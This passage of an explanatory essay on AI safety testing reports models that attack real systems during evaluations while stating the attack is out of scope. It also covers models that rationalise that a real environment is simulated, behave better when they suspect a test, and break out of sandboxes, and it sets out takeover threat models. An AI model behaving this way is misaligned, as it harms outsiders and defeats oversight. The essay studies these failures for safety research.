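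A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when three more turns of the model's own work followed it. The original run contained almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction given only at the start might have had little effect by the end.

AISI ran similar experiments on its own worst case. Agents on long tasks periodically write a summary of their work and continue from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added to this summary up to 16 details showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 details, Mythos 5 continued its attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. But when the researchers stopped it and asked about the attack, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm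 a real person. When they added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

This gap between answers and actions makes asking a model questions a less reliable way to test it. Mythos 5 would have correctly answered questions about whom it was allowed to attack. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which never continued the attack.

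Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers have one. All 15 favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. The researchers think this points to "motivated reasoning", and suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found no single root cause. It saw biased reasoning in some training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on.

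### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. The ability is easier to measure than the tendency. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test.

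Each score is the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chat. These models are now well behind the best, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

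A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Researchers can check by reading the model's written reasoning, questioning it afterwards or examining the activity inside its network, but these methods can give very different answers. In AISI's simulated tests, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment 45% of the time. Asking about a test's purpose may itself prompt the suspicion.

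Looking inside the network can reveal suspicions that the model never writes down. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had suspected a test without writing this down in about 29% of transcripts from its behavioural tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Developers would most like to trust tests of shutdown resistance and other situations in which people might lose control of an AI, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the figure was highest in those tests.

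Models also make the opposite mistake, treating real use as possibly simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal use in the system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, published in September 2026. At that rate, a million real sessions would include about 7,600 with such signs.

### How awareness weakens a clean result

A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes it look safer than it is. A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated may instead attack because it thinks no real people are involved. In that case the test may exaggerate the danger, but only if the model can reliably recognise real people when it encounters them, and the 2026 incidents make that hard to assume.

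AISI had both problems when it built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the attacks were. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the agent instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
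| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model was right that its surroundings were fake. AISI still counts the model's attacks against it, because its instructions ruled them out whether or not the surroundings were real. This seems a fair way to judge whether the model follows its instructions, but it doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra would do to a real person.

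The zeros are weaker evidence about real use if the models recognised the tests. Opus 5.5 attempted no delivery in 300 runs, so by the rule of three its rate in situations like these should be below about 1%. But suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises the test in 90% of those runs and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 30 runs are evidence about its behaviour in real use, and 30 clean runs only put the rate below about 10%. If it recognised the test every time, no number of clean runs would put an upper limit on its rate in real use.

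There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested for alignment and more when they were not. After reading transcripts by hand, AISI's researchers thought such awareness might partly explain Opus 5.5's restraint. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often, so AISI could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

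Anthropic is more optimistic. It found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training, and thinks this may explain some of the newer models' improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute, although both causes could be at work. The Mythos 5 replays suggest that a model's stated view of its surroundings may have little effect on what it does, since its actions barely changed when its statements did.

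Test design also made a large difference. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. In AISI's 100 challenges, the same models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. The tests differed, and Anthropic's had no solution within the permitted scope. But a developer who saw only AISI's figures would have been far more confident in the models than one who saw only Anthropic's.

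GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in AISI's new challenges, but when AISI restarted it in the middle of the July attack, it often continued the attack. Someone who tests an agent only from the beginning of a task will miss this behavior.

These tests also could not rule out a model that sabotages research only when confident of success. After finding no sabotage in earlier tests of three Claude models, UK AISI cautioned that a sophisticated model might behave this way. Such a model could pass every test in which its chances looked poor.

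### Volkswagen's cars

Engineers have previously dealt with a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, a car runs on rollers and nobody steers. When the software detected test conditions, it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

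More laboratory tests would have produced the same reassuring results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. European regulators later added road tests to the approval process for new cars.

The comparison with AI is limited because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test-detecting routine deliberately. Investigators could look for it in the code, work out which signals triggered it and hold people responsible. A language model can learn to recognise tests as it learns in training what documents and computer systems look like. No one has to design this ability, just as no one designed the J-2 engine's misleading test results, and no one can read off a list of the clues the model uses.

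Volkswagen designed its software to cheat, whereas a model may act more cautiously in a test simply because the situation looks suspicious, as a driver slows down on seeing a police car. This is less sinister than fraud, but it still makes the test a poor predictor of how the model will act in deployment.

Testing cars on the road was harmless, since a test car emits no more than any other car of its kind. But testing a hacking agent realistically on the open internet puts strangers at risk, as AISI found.

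### Realism and containment

UK AISI had a good reason to provide internet access, because an agent without it might look less capable than it is. The institute says it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't reassess it quickly enough as models improved. It now says, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

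Cutting agents off completely is safer, but realistic isolation is difficult. UK AISI once put an open-source agent in a sealed environment, called a sandbox, and tried to hide its location from it. According to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent named the institute, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activities.

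AISI is building finer network controls to constrain agents while keeping the tests realistic. A control could, for example, let an agent read public websites but not create accounts or send messages. The agent might notice the restrictions, but many real office networks have similar ones, so a blocked request would not necessarily reveal that the agent is being tested.

Testers can also state plainly which systems are out of bounds. This takes little effort, and they should usually do it when a mistake could affect real people. But customers won't always give such clear instructions, so a developer also needs to know what an agent does without them. Testing this in a sealed simulation is safer, even if the result is less certain.

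The third option is to watch the agent and stop it in time. AISI isolated the machines within an hour of its alert on 28 July, but the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself.

Anthropic tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning afterwards and looks for sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The hacking filters on Fable 5, the public model from the same generation, would have blocked all three of the incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. That is reassuring about ordinary customers' use, but testers will keep switching the filters off, so their tests need other protection.

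### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes OpenAI has made. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, the kind of structured argument that Waymo makes for its cars. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

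Removing live internet access is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it works even if nobody notices what the model is doing. Fast shutdown helps only after somebody orders it. If AISI had been able to stop its agents in 35 seconds, the episode, which lasted about three days, would have been less than an hour shorter.

A developer whose safety case relies on a model's good behaviour in tests has to show that the model would behave the same way if it didn't recognise that it was being tested. The developer can avoid some of this difficulty by arguing that the model could do little damage even if it tried, and by testing the containment to support that argument. This works better for a model kept in a laboratory than for one that customers will connect to their email and company files.

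The Institute for Security and Technology draws a broader conclusion from Mythos Preview, arguing that testing before deployment can no longer be the main means of control and that more effort should go into staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This follows fairly naturally from the evidence on awareness, since a developer can count what an agent really does in use. Tests still need containment, however, because all the 2026 incidents happened in testing.

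### Outsiders inside the companies

Anthropic changed its mind between July and September. This is a good reason to let outsiders see the evidence, because they could not have corrected the company's first account from that account alone.

On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR is also investigating the four incidents. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

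Embedded evaluators can read complete transcripts and question the staff who designed a test, so they are better placed than outsiders to notice when a model's awareness of being tested affected a result. But their access depends on agreements with the companies they examine and can be withdrawn, whereas a bank can't refuse its examiner. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, which it had never done before, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

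The European Union may be able to compel more. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems.

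It isn't clear whether the Act covers what happened. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption applies to such tests. The exemption covers research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic meant to test its agents in a simulation, but they acted in the real world. If such an accident doesn't count as real-world testing, a developer that reached live systems by mistake could keep the exemption, while one that openly arranged a trial on the same systems could lose it.

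## Starship's first flight and the dispute over AI that must work the first time

SpaceX deliberately tests its Starship rocket in real flights and accepts that it may lose the rocket, whereas Anthropic's agents reached the outside world by accident. Starship has a 33-engine booster, called Super Heavy, and a spacecraft on top, called the ship. SpaceX wants both to fly back and land. Before the first launch, on 20 April 2023, Musk gave it about a 50% chance of success and said he would be satisfied if the rocket got well away from the pad before something went wrong. It exploded after four minutes, and people soon argued about whether anyone could develop very powerful AI in the same way.

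### Four minutes of flight

SpaceX had flown prototypes of the ship alone between 2019 and 2021, losing several before one survived its landing. In February 2023 it static-fired the booster on the launch pad, and 31 of the 33 engines lit, at about half thrust.

That firing was also SpaceX's main evidence that the pad would survive a launch. The pad had no trench to divert the exhaust and no water system to absorb the heat and noise. Musk had written in 2020 that leaving out a flame diverter "could turn out to be a mistake". SpaceX was building a water-cooled steel plate to go under the rocket, but it wasn't ready, and the company judged from the static fire that the concrete would last for one launch.

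The exhaust instead dug a crater and threw debris into the sea, nearly 800 metres away. Musk suggested that the engines at full power had shattered the concrete rather than eroding it. If he was right, the half-thrust test could easily have misled engineers. They can measure how fast concrete erodes and extrapolate, but concrete that is about to crack may look undamaged.

Three engines failed to start properly, so the rocket left with 30 and slid sideways off the pad. More engines failed on the way up. Propellant leaked and burned in the tail, and the fires cut the flight computer's connection to most of the engines, much as a fire in the tail had doomed the first N1. After 85 seconds SpaceX could no longer steer the rocket. It climbed to about 39 kilometres and began to tumble with the ship still attached. The destruct system fired explosive charges to break open the tanks, but the rocket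 held together for roughly another 40 seconds.

Before the launch, the FAA had expected "no significant impact" on the region. The launch injured nobody, but it scattered debris over 156 hectares of company land and state park and started a small fire. Grit fell on Port Isabel, a town about ten kilometres away, where some residents also reported broken windows. Two university laboratories later identified the grit as beach sand from under the pad and found no health hazard.

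The FAA grounded Starship while SpaceX investigated under the agency's supervision. The investigation closed in September with 63 corrective actions, including changes to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger pad and more testing of safety-critical systems. SpaceX flew again on 18 November 2023. This time all 33 engines burned throughout the booster's ascent and the two stages separated, though SpaceX then lost both.

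So the first flight did teach SpaceX things it used on the second. The pad damage is harder to defend as a lesson, because SpaceX was already building the fix and could have waited for it.

### How the rules make a failure tolerable

The FAA doesn't require a test rocket to work. It limits the harm that the public can expect from a launch, whether the rocket works or not. In simplified form, a company has to estimate

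E = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ,

where each p is the chance of a particular accident and each c is the number of people outside the operation whom it would kill or seriously injure. Under federal launch rules, E may not exceed 0.0001, or one expected casualty in 10,000 launches. A separate rule limits the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million per launch. SpaceX can therefore fly a rocket that has a 50% chance of exploding, provided that an explosion would cause no more than 0.0002 casualties on average.

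The easiest way to reduce E is to empty the places where debris might fall. Before a Starship launch, officials close the nearby beach and road and warn ships and aircraft away from areas along the route. The destruct system is meant to keep a stray rocket from leaving those areas. A delay of 40 seconds did no harm high over the Gulf of Mexico, but it could have done serious harm if the rocket had been heading towards a town. Musk expected requalifying the destruct system to delay the second launch more than anything else.

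SpaceX also aimed most of Starship's early flights just short of orbit, so a ship that lost control would fall back within about an hour along a known path. One that failed in orbit could come down almost anywhere beneath its path.

### Fifteen flights

Starship had flown 15 times by the middle of November 2026.

| Flights | Dates | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | April and November 2023 | SpaceX lost both rockets before the ship reached its planned path |
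| 3 to 6 | March to November 2024 | All four ships reached their planned paths, and the launch tower caught a returning booster for the first time |
| 7 to 9 | January to May 2025 | A redesigned ship failed three times, twice during the ascent |
| 10 and 11 | August and October 2025 | Both ships released dummy satellites and came down under control |
| 12 and 13 | May and July 2026 | A newer version's ships came down under control, but its boosters hit the sea at high speed |
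| 14 and 15 | September and November 2026 | The first flight to orbit, then the first catch of a returning ship |

Starship first reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, three and a half years after its first flight. On the fifteenth, the ship released 26 working satellites, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The tower caught the ship the next day, according to PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026). The booster missed its planned catch and came down in the Gulf.

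SpaceX flew four ships in a row to their planned paths, then changed the design and lost the next three in 2025. Those failures are a warning about learning by trial, because an earlier design had earned part of the good record, as happens with Waymo's software updates.

Those failures also affected people outside SpaceX. When the seventh Starship exploded on 16 January 2025, its debris fell through busy airspace over the Caribbean. In *We're Too Close to the Debris*, Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026) identified 21 aircraft that appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the danger zone. Controllers kept the airspace closed for 86 minutes. One rerouted jet with 283 passengers ran so low on fuel that its pilot declared an emergency and flew through a debris zone to reach an airport. The FAA had predicted "minor or minimal" disruption. The debris damaged no aircraft, but another Starship exploded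 over the region less than two months later.

Outsiders can't easily check how close this came to an accident. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) reports that SpaceX used tourists' videos to help track debris from one explosion and that the FAA refused to release information showing where debris had fallen.

The FAA does still stop flights after a failure. It required another investigation after the twelfth flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). But it has loosened a different protection. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, explains that the agency used to let at most 6,412 aircraft a year cross the outer parts of the hazard areas around launches and re-entries. It allowed none into the most dangerous parts, and still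 doesn't. With that cap, the FAA calculated a 95% chance of no fatal accident in 80 years. If each crossing carries a risk r,

e^(−80 × 6,412 × r) = 0.95,

which makes r one in ten million. In June 2026 the FAA removed the cap. Each crossing may be as safe as before, but the total risk can now grow with the number of launches. The casualty limit has the same weakness because it applies to one launch at a time. Musk hopes for as many as 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, and at the legal limit that many launches would mean one expected casualty every year.

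### "Neither is any other human"

Soon after the first explosion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, posted about it. He wrote that someone whose most powerful rocket doesn't reach orbit and land perfectly the first time may be a great chief executive of a rocket company but is "not qualified to run an AGI company". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. "Neither is any other human", he added, and he called for work on AGI to be shut down.

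Many readers took this as an attack on SpaceX, which Yudkowsky said he hadn't intended. He believes a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Its makers would not survive to correct their mistake, so he argues they would have to succeed the first time.

He then argued that if people could hurriedly build something as unprecedented as a superintelligence and have it work the first time, they should be able to do the same with a large rocket, which is an easier task. Because our biggest rockets explode on their first flights, he concluded that we probably don't have that ability. Yudkowsky accepted that Musk couldn't have made the first Starship flight perfect and shouldn't have tried.

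Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Musk was not qualified to run an AGI company but thought the comparison failed. He argued that Musk's plans did not depend on succeeding the first time, and that a rocket company can accept a failure because it learns from it. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, objected that the risk trade-off was totally different in the two cases.

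Yudkowsky conceded that if these two had misread the post, he had written it badly, but he stood by the argument. He said Musk would have preferred a perfect flight and had not intended the rocket to fail where it did.

Even with that answer, the evidence is weak. A failure is evidence about a company's ability only if a more able company would have been less likely to fail. A very able company might also have launched early, since losing a prototype was cheaper than another year of analysis. SpaceX launched without the steel plate because it was in a hurry, which is evidence about its priorities but not much evidence about the limits of engineering. Other rockets also count against the claim that people can't succeed on the first attempt. Falcon Heavy and Saturn V both reached orbit on their first flights, and the N1 and Ariane 5 did not, so it is possible but far from dependable.

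But Graham's objection doesn't address the more worrying half of Yudkowsky's argument. The FAA can tolerate a 50% chance of failure because it has kept people away from the explosion. If a regulator applied the same limit of 0.0001 expected casualties to an AI that might kill eight billion people, the chance of those deaths would have to be below one in 80 trillion. Nobody could demonstrate that with tests. People might reasonably accept a higher risk in return for large benefits, but they couldn't justify doing so by pointing to how rockets are developed.

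### No second try, but many experiments

Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) who had worked at OpenAI, accepted for the sake of argument that deploying powerful AI without losing control was exactly as hard as flying a rocket correctly on its first attempt, with twice the thrust of anything tested before. He argued that even then, Starship's explosion showed only that avoiding failure takes extra resources.

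Adding 10% to the cost would be significant but manageable. Doubling it would be a problem, though nowhere near doom, and multiplying it by ten would create a hard political problem. Christiano thought the explosion showed that a perfect first flight would have added at least 1%, or perhaps 10%, to the cost of developing Starship. He concluded that an AI company can't count on the fastest and easiest approach working. It may have to give up a technical lead, or help bring about rules that stop competitors from taking the easy route.

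Christiano also thought the argument confused having "no opportunity to experiment" with being unable to retry after a failure. Engineers who get one launch can still fire engines on a stand, build small prototypes and test parts until they break. He agreed that without experiments, nobody could get even a 50% chance of a successful first launch at a reasonable cost. AI developers can also experiment on weaker models and in closed environments, even if they get only one attempt at the dangerous step.

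Another participant guessed that cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% would take ten times as much money and time. If that pattern held, a $5 billion programme with a 10% chance of failure would need $500 billion to reach 0.1%. Christiano thought this a reasonable rough guess but not very relevant, since he was discussing how to make near-certain failure less likely. The guess becomes relevant if failure means extinction, because a 10% chance of that would still be appalling.

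### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument without relying on Starship in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, divides AI development into a period before AI is strong enough to kill everyone or to resist correction, and a period after, when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers have to learn how to align AI in the first period, and their methods then have to work in the second.

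Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers can experiment, but they argue that no safe experiment includes the condition that matters, an AI with a real chance to take over. They compare this to choosing a dictator. You might first make your colleague Bob the mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching Bob and can take the job away, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do if he had an army and could intimidate a parliament.

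Researchers could try to fool a weaker AI into believing it had such a chance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI fooled this way is not the one to worry about. They also distinguish between being told you have a weapon and having built one. A scientist who understood minds well enough might work out from an AI's internal states what it would do with a real opportunity. But the prediction would depend on a theory nobody had tested under those conditions, and the AI's mind might change a lot as it became more capable.

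They offer physics as an example of how a good theory can fail. Newton's laws predicted the motion of almost everything that people could observe, and one of the few signs of trouble was a tiny error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Yet anyone who relied on those laws to deliver a cargo at close to the speed of light would have failed. A regulator would have needed a lot of courage to forbid such a delivery because of that error.

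Newton's laws are accurate enough for every rocket flight described so far, including those to the Moon, even though Newton wrote them long before anyone went there. Knowledge can carry over to a new situation if the same causes are at work. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to think that AI will change in ways that matter, but their argument doesn't establish how much of today's knowledge will stop applying.

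### What engineers do when they get one try

Some devices do have to work the first time. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built part of NASA's Parker Solar Probe. The probe flies through the corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere. Nobody could test the part there beforehand, but it worked.

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes describes how such teams work. They first establish exactly what the device must do and what conditions it will face, such as heat and vibration. They build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts, including what happens when a part fails. Then they compare these models with simulations and laboratory tests of vibration, vacuum, radiation and temperature.

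The teams take as many measurements as they can in each test and check them against the predictions, because a device that passes with an unexpected reading may contain something missing from the model. They also inspect every stage of assembly, study near misses and rely on people who are careful even when nobody is watching. Even then, Byrnes says, nobody really counts on a device until a realistic full-scale test has also matched the predictions. The solar probe was an exception because no such test was possible.

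Byrnes was partly answering Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who had urged AI safety researchers to adopt practices from other kinds of engineering. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages specifying how AI should behave in different applications and what errors people could accept. Byrnes agrees that AI needs something as rigorous as high-reliability engineering, but thinks nobody knows how to do it.

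His main example is an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it would likewise think of things its owners hadn't, so no one can list the right actions for it in advance the way a bridge designer can specify how far a bridge may sway.

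Byrnes objects to specifying an AGI's behavior through a list of things it must not do, such as break the law. He argues that a capable AGI told to follow the letter of a long list would find loopholes. If it reliably followed the spirit of the rules, it would need only one rule, not to do bad things. He suspects that a useful specification would cover an AGI's motives instead of its actions. Engineers would then need to understand how training produces motives well enough to predict them in new conditions, and Byrnes says he doesn't know how to reach that understanding.

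One reader of the essay pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, and another said that the models are fairly easy to align this way. These are fair replies about current products, but Byrnes is asking for an engineering reason to believe that a specification will still hold in a situation nobody has tried.

### Will progress be gradual enough?

Developers may never have to make one large jump in capability. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, they can test their methods on one generation and fix the problems before the next. They would first encounter bad motives in models too weak to do much damage. By the time an AI could overpower people, its developers would have years of experience and many slightly weaker AIs to help monitor it. This argument extends the case for iterative deployment that OpenAI made after withdrawing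 its GPT-4o update, and it is probably the best reason to expect things to go well.

Byrnes answers that taking smaller steps doesn't solve the problem, because at some point, whether in months or decades, millions of very capable AIs will have opportunities in the world that no sandbox can safely give them. Similarly, if physicists feared that a nuclear bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere, they would gain nothing by exploding one a tenth as large and then, if the atmosphere didn't ignite, one twice as large as that.

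This is a good argument against tests that record only whether disaster happened. It is weaker if the physicists also measure how quickly the fireball heats the air and how quickly the energy escapes, and compare both with a theory. The scientists who built the first atomic bombs addressed this fear with calculations. Gradual progress helps most when developers can measure something that changes steadily as the danger approaches. They can do this reasonably well for an AI's skill at hacking, but they have no comparable measure of how an AI would respond to its first real chance of taking power.

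Good behaviour by weaker models is still evidence about how stronger ones will behave. In the story, Bob may already want power and be hiding it, but developers influence a model's motives through training. Suppose many generations of models behaved well when they had real access to money, code and private data, in situations they didn't recognise as tests. The simplest explanation would be that they had no hidden wish for power. People reason the same way, usually correctly, when they promote a colleague in stages.

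The attacks on real systems in 2026 showed that a model can identify an action as wrong and still take it. They also gave developers a warning while the damage was small, as supporters of gradual progress expect.

Having many AIs might also help. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that if 99.9% of them are aligned, the task is to build a reliable institution from unreliable members. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, as Ariane 5's two guidance units did. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a scheme in which superintelligences police one another would itself have to work the first time.

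Another reader proposed making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks first. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. A system can be 99.99% reliable in the conditions its makers tested and fail completely in others. Narrow reliability is useful, but developers still need to predict how the system will behave outside the tested conditions.

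### Restricting systems that nobody can test safely

If no safe test can show whether a system is dangerous, one answer is not to build it. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and two colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should prepare for such systems, focusing on agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods. Such an agent learns to take the actions that bring it the most reward. If people control the reward, a sufficiently capable agent might get more by taking that control and preventing them from regaining it.

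If testers leave the opportunity out, such an agent can recognise the test, behave well and reveal nothing, but if they include a real opportunity, the test may cause the disaster. Cohen and colleagues therefore proposed that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and governments should closely control the resources needed to build them.

This is much stricter than the FAA's approach to Starship, but the same reasoning leads to both. The FAA allows a dangerous trial when the company can contain a failure, and Cohen and colleagues describe a trial that nobody knows how to contain.

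The difficulty is deciding which systems the rule should cover. A regulator would have to draw the line below the dangerous level, using signs that appear before anyone has built a dangerous system. A line set too low will stop useful and harmless agents, while with one set too high, the first clear sign may come too late. Developers also now use reinforcement learning to train ordinary commercial agents for long tasks, so the rule can't be limited to unusual research.

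### Limits that rise in steps

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on AI capability that could rise over time. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, they wrote that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on a limit and pass it only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. They would then face the next limit, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

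The limits need a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and later training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. If a pretrained model gives the correct fragment a probability pᵢ at each of N places, its loss is

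L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N,

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to large differences in ability, so a limit would have to be set precisely.

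In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress and thanks OpenAI for publishing its figures. He also quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity to limits on computing power, since much of the recent progress has come from using computers more efficiently.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised loss as a research tool but found it inadequate as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o only 127. A company could obey the limit and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks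 may be the more dangerous path. Companies could also game the measure, and they can't compare their results while each uses its own private code.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on perplexity would slow AI progress. It compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capabilities rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because companies would move money and staff from pretraining to later stages.

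In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) thinks the proposal amounts to no limits. This is too harsh if companies really have to stop until they have adequate safeguards. But The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman name no outside body to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. SpaceX, by contrast, investigates its own failures but needs the FAA's agreement before it can fly again.

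Raising capability limits in steps also doesn't solve the first-try problem. At one of those steps, a model may become able to overpower people, and its developers may not know which one. Stopping at each limit gives them time to study the models they have, but this protects them at the next step only if what they learn is still true of a more capable model.

### Where the sides really differ

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Byrnes all accept that a sufficiently powerful and badly aligned AI might leave no second chance, and that people can experiment before they build it. They disagree most about how well the lessons of those experiments will carry over to it. Developers could gather evidence by writing down, before they train each new model, how they expect their alignment methods to work on it. A run of accurate forecasts across large jumps in capability would support Christiano, while methods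 that repeatedly failed as models became more capable would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Even if the forecasts were accurate, Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that the jump from Before to After is unlike all the earlier ones, and no safe experiment can refute that directly.

Understanding could partly make up for this, as it did for the solar probe. One team could train models with hidden bad motives and challenge another to find those motives and predict when the models would act on them. If researchers could do this reliably for motives and situations they had never seen, they would have the beginnings of what Byrnes asks for. Success only on familiar examples would be much weaker evidence of that understanding.

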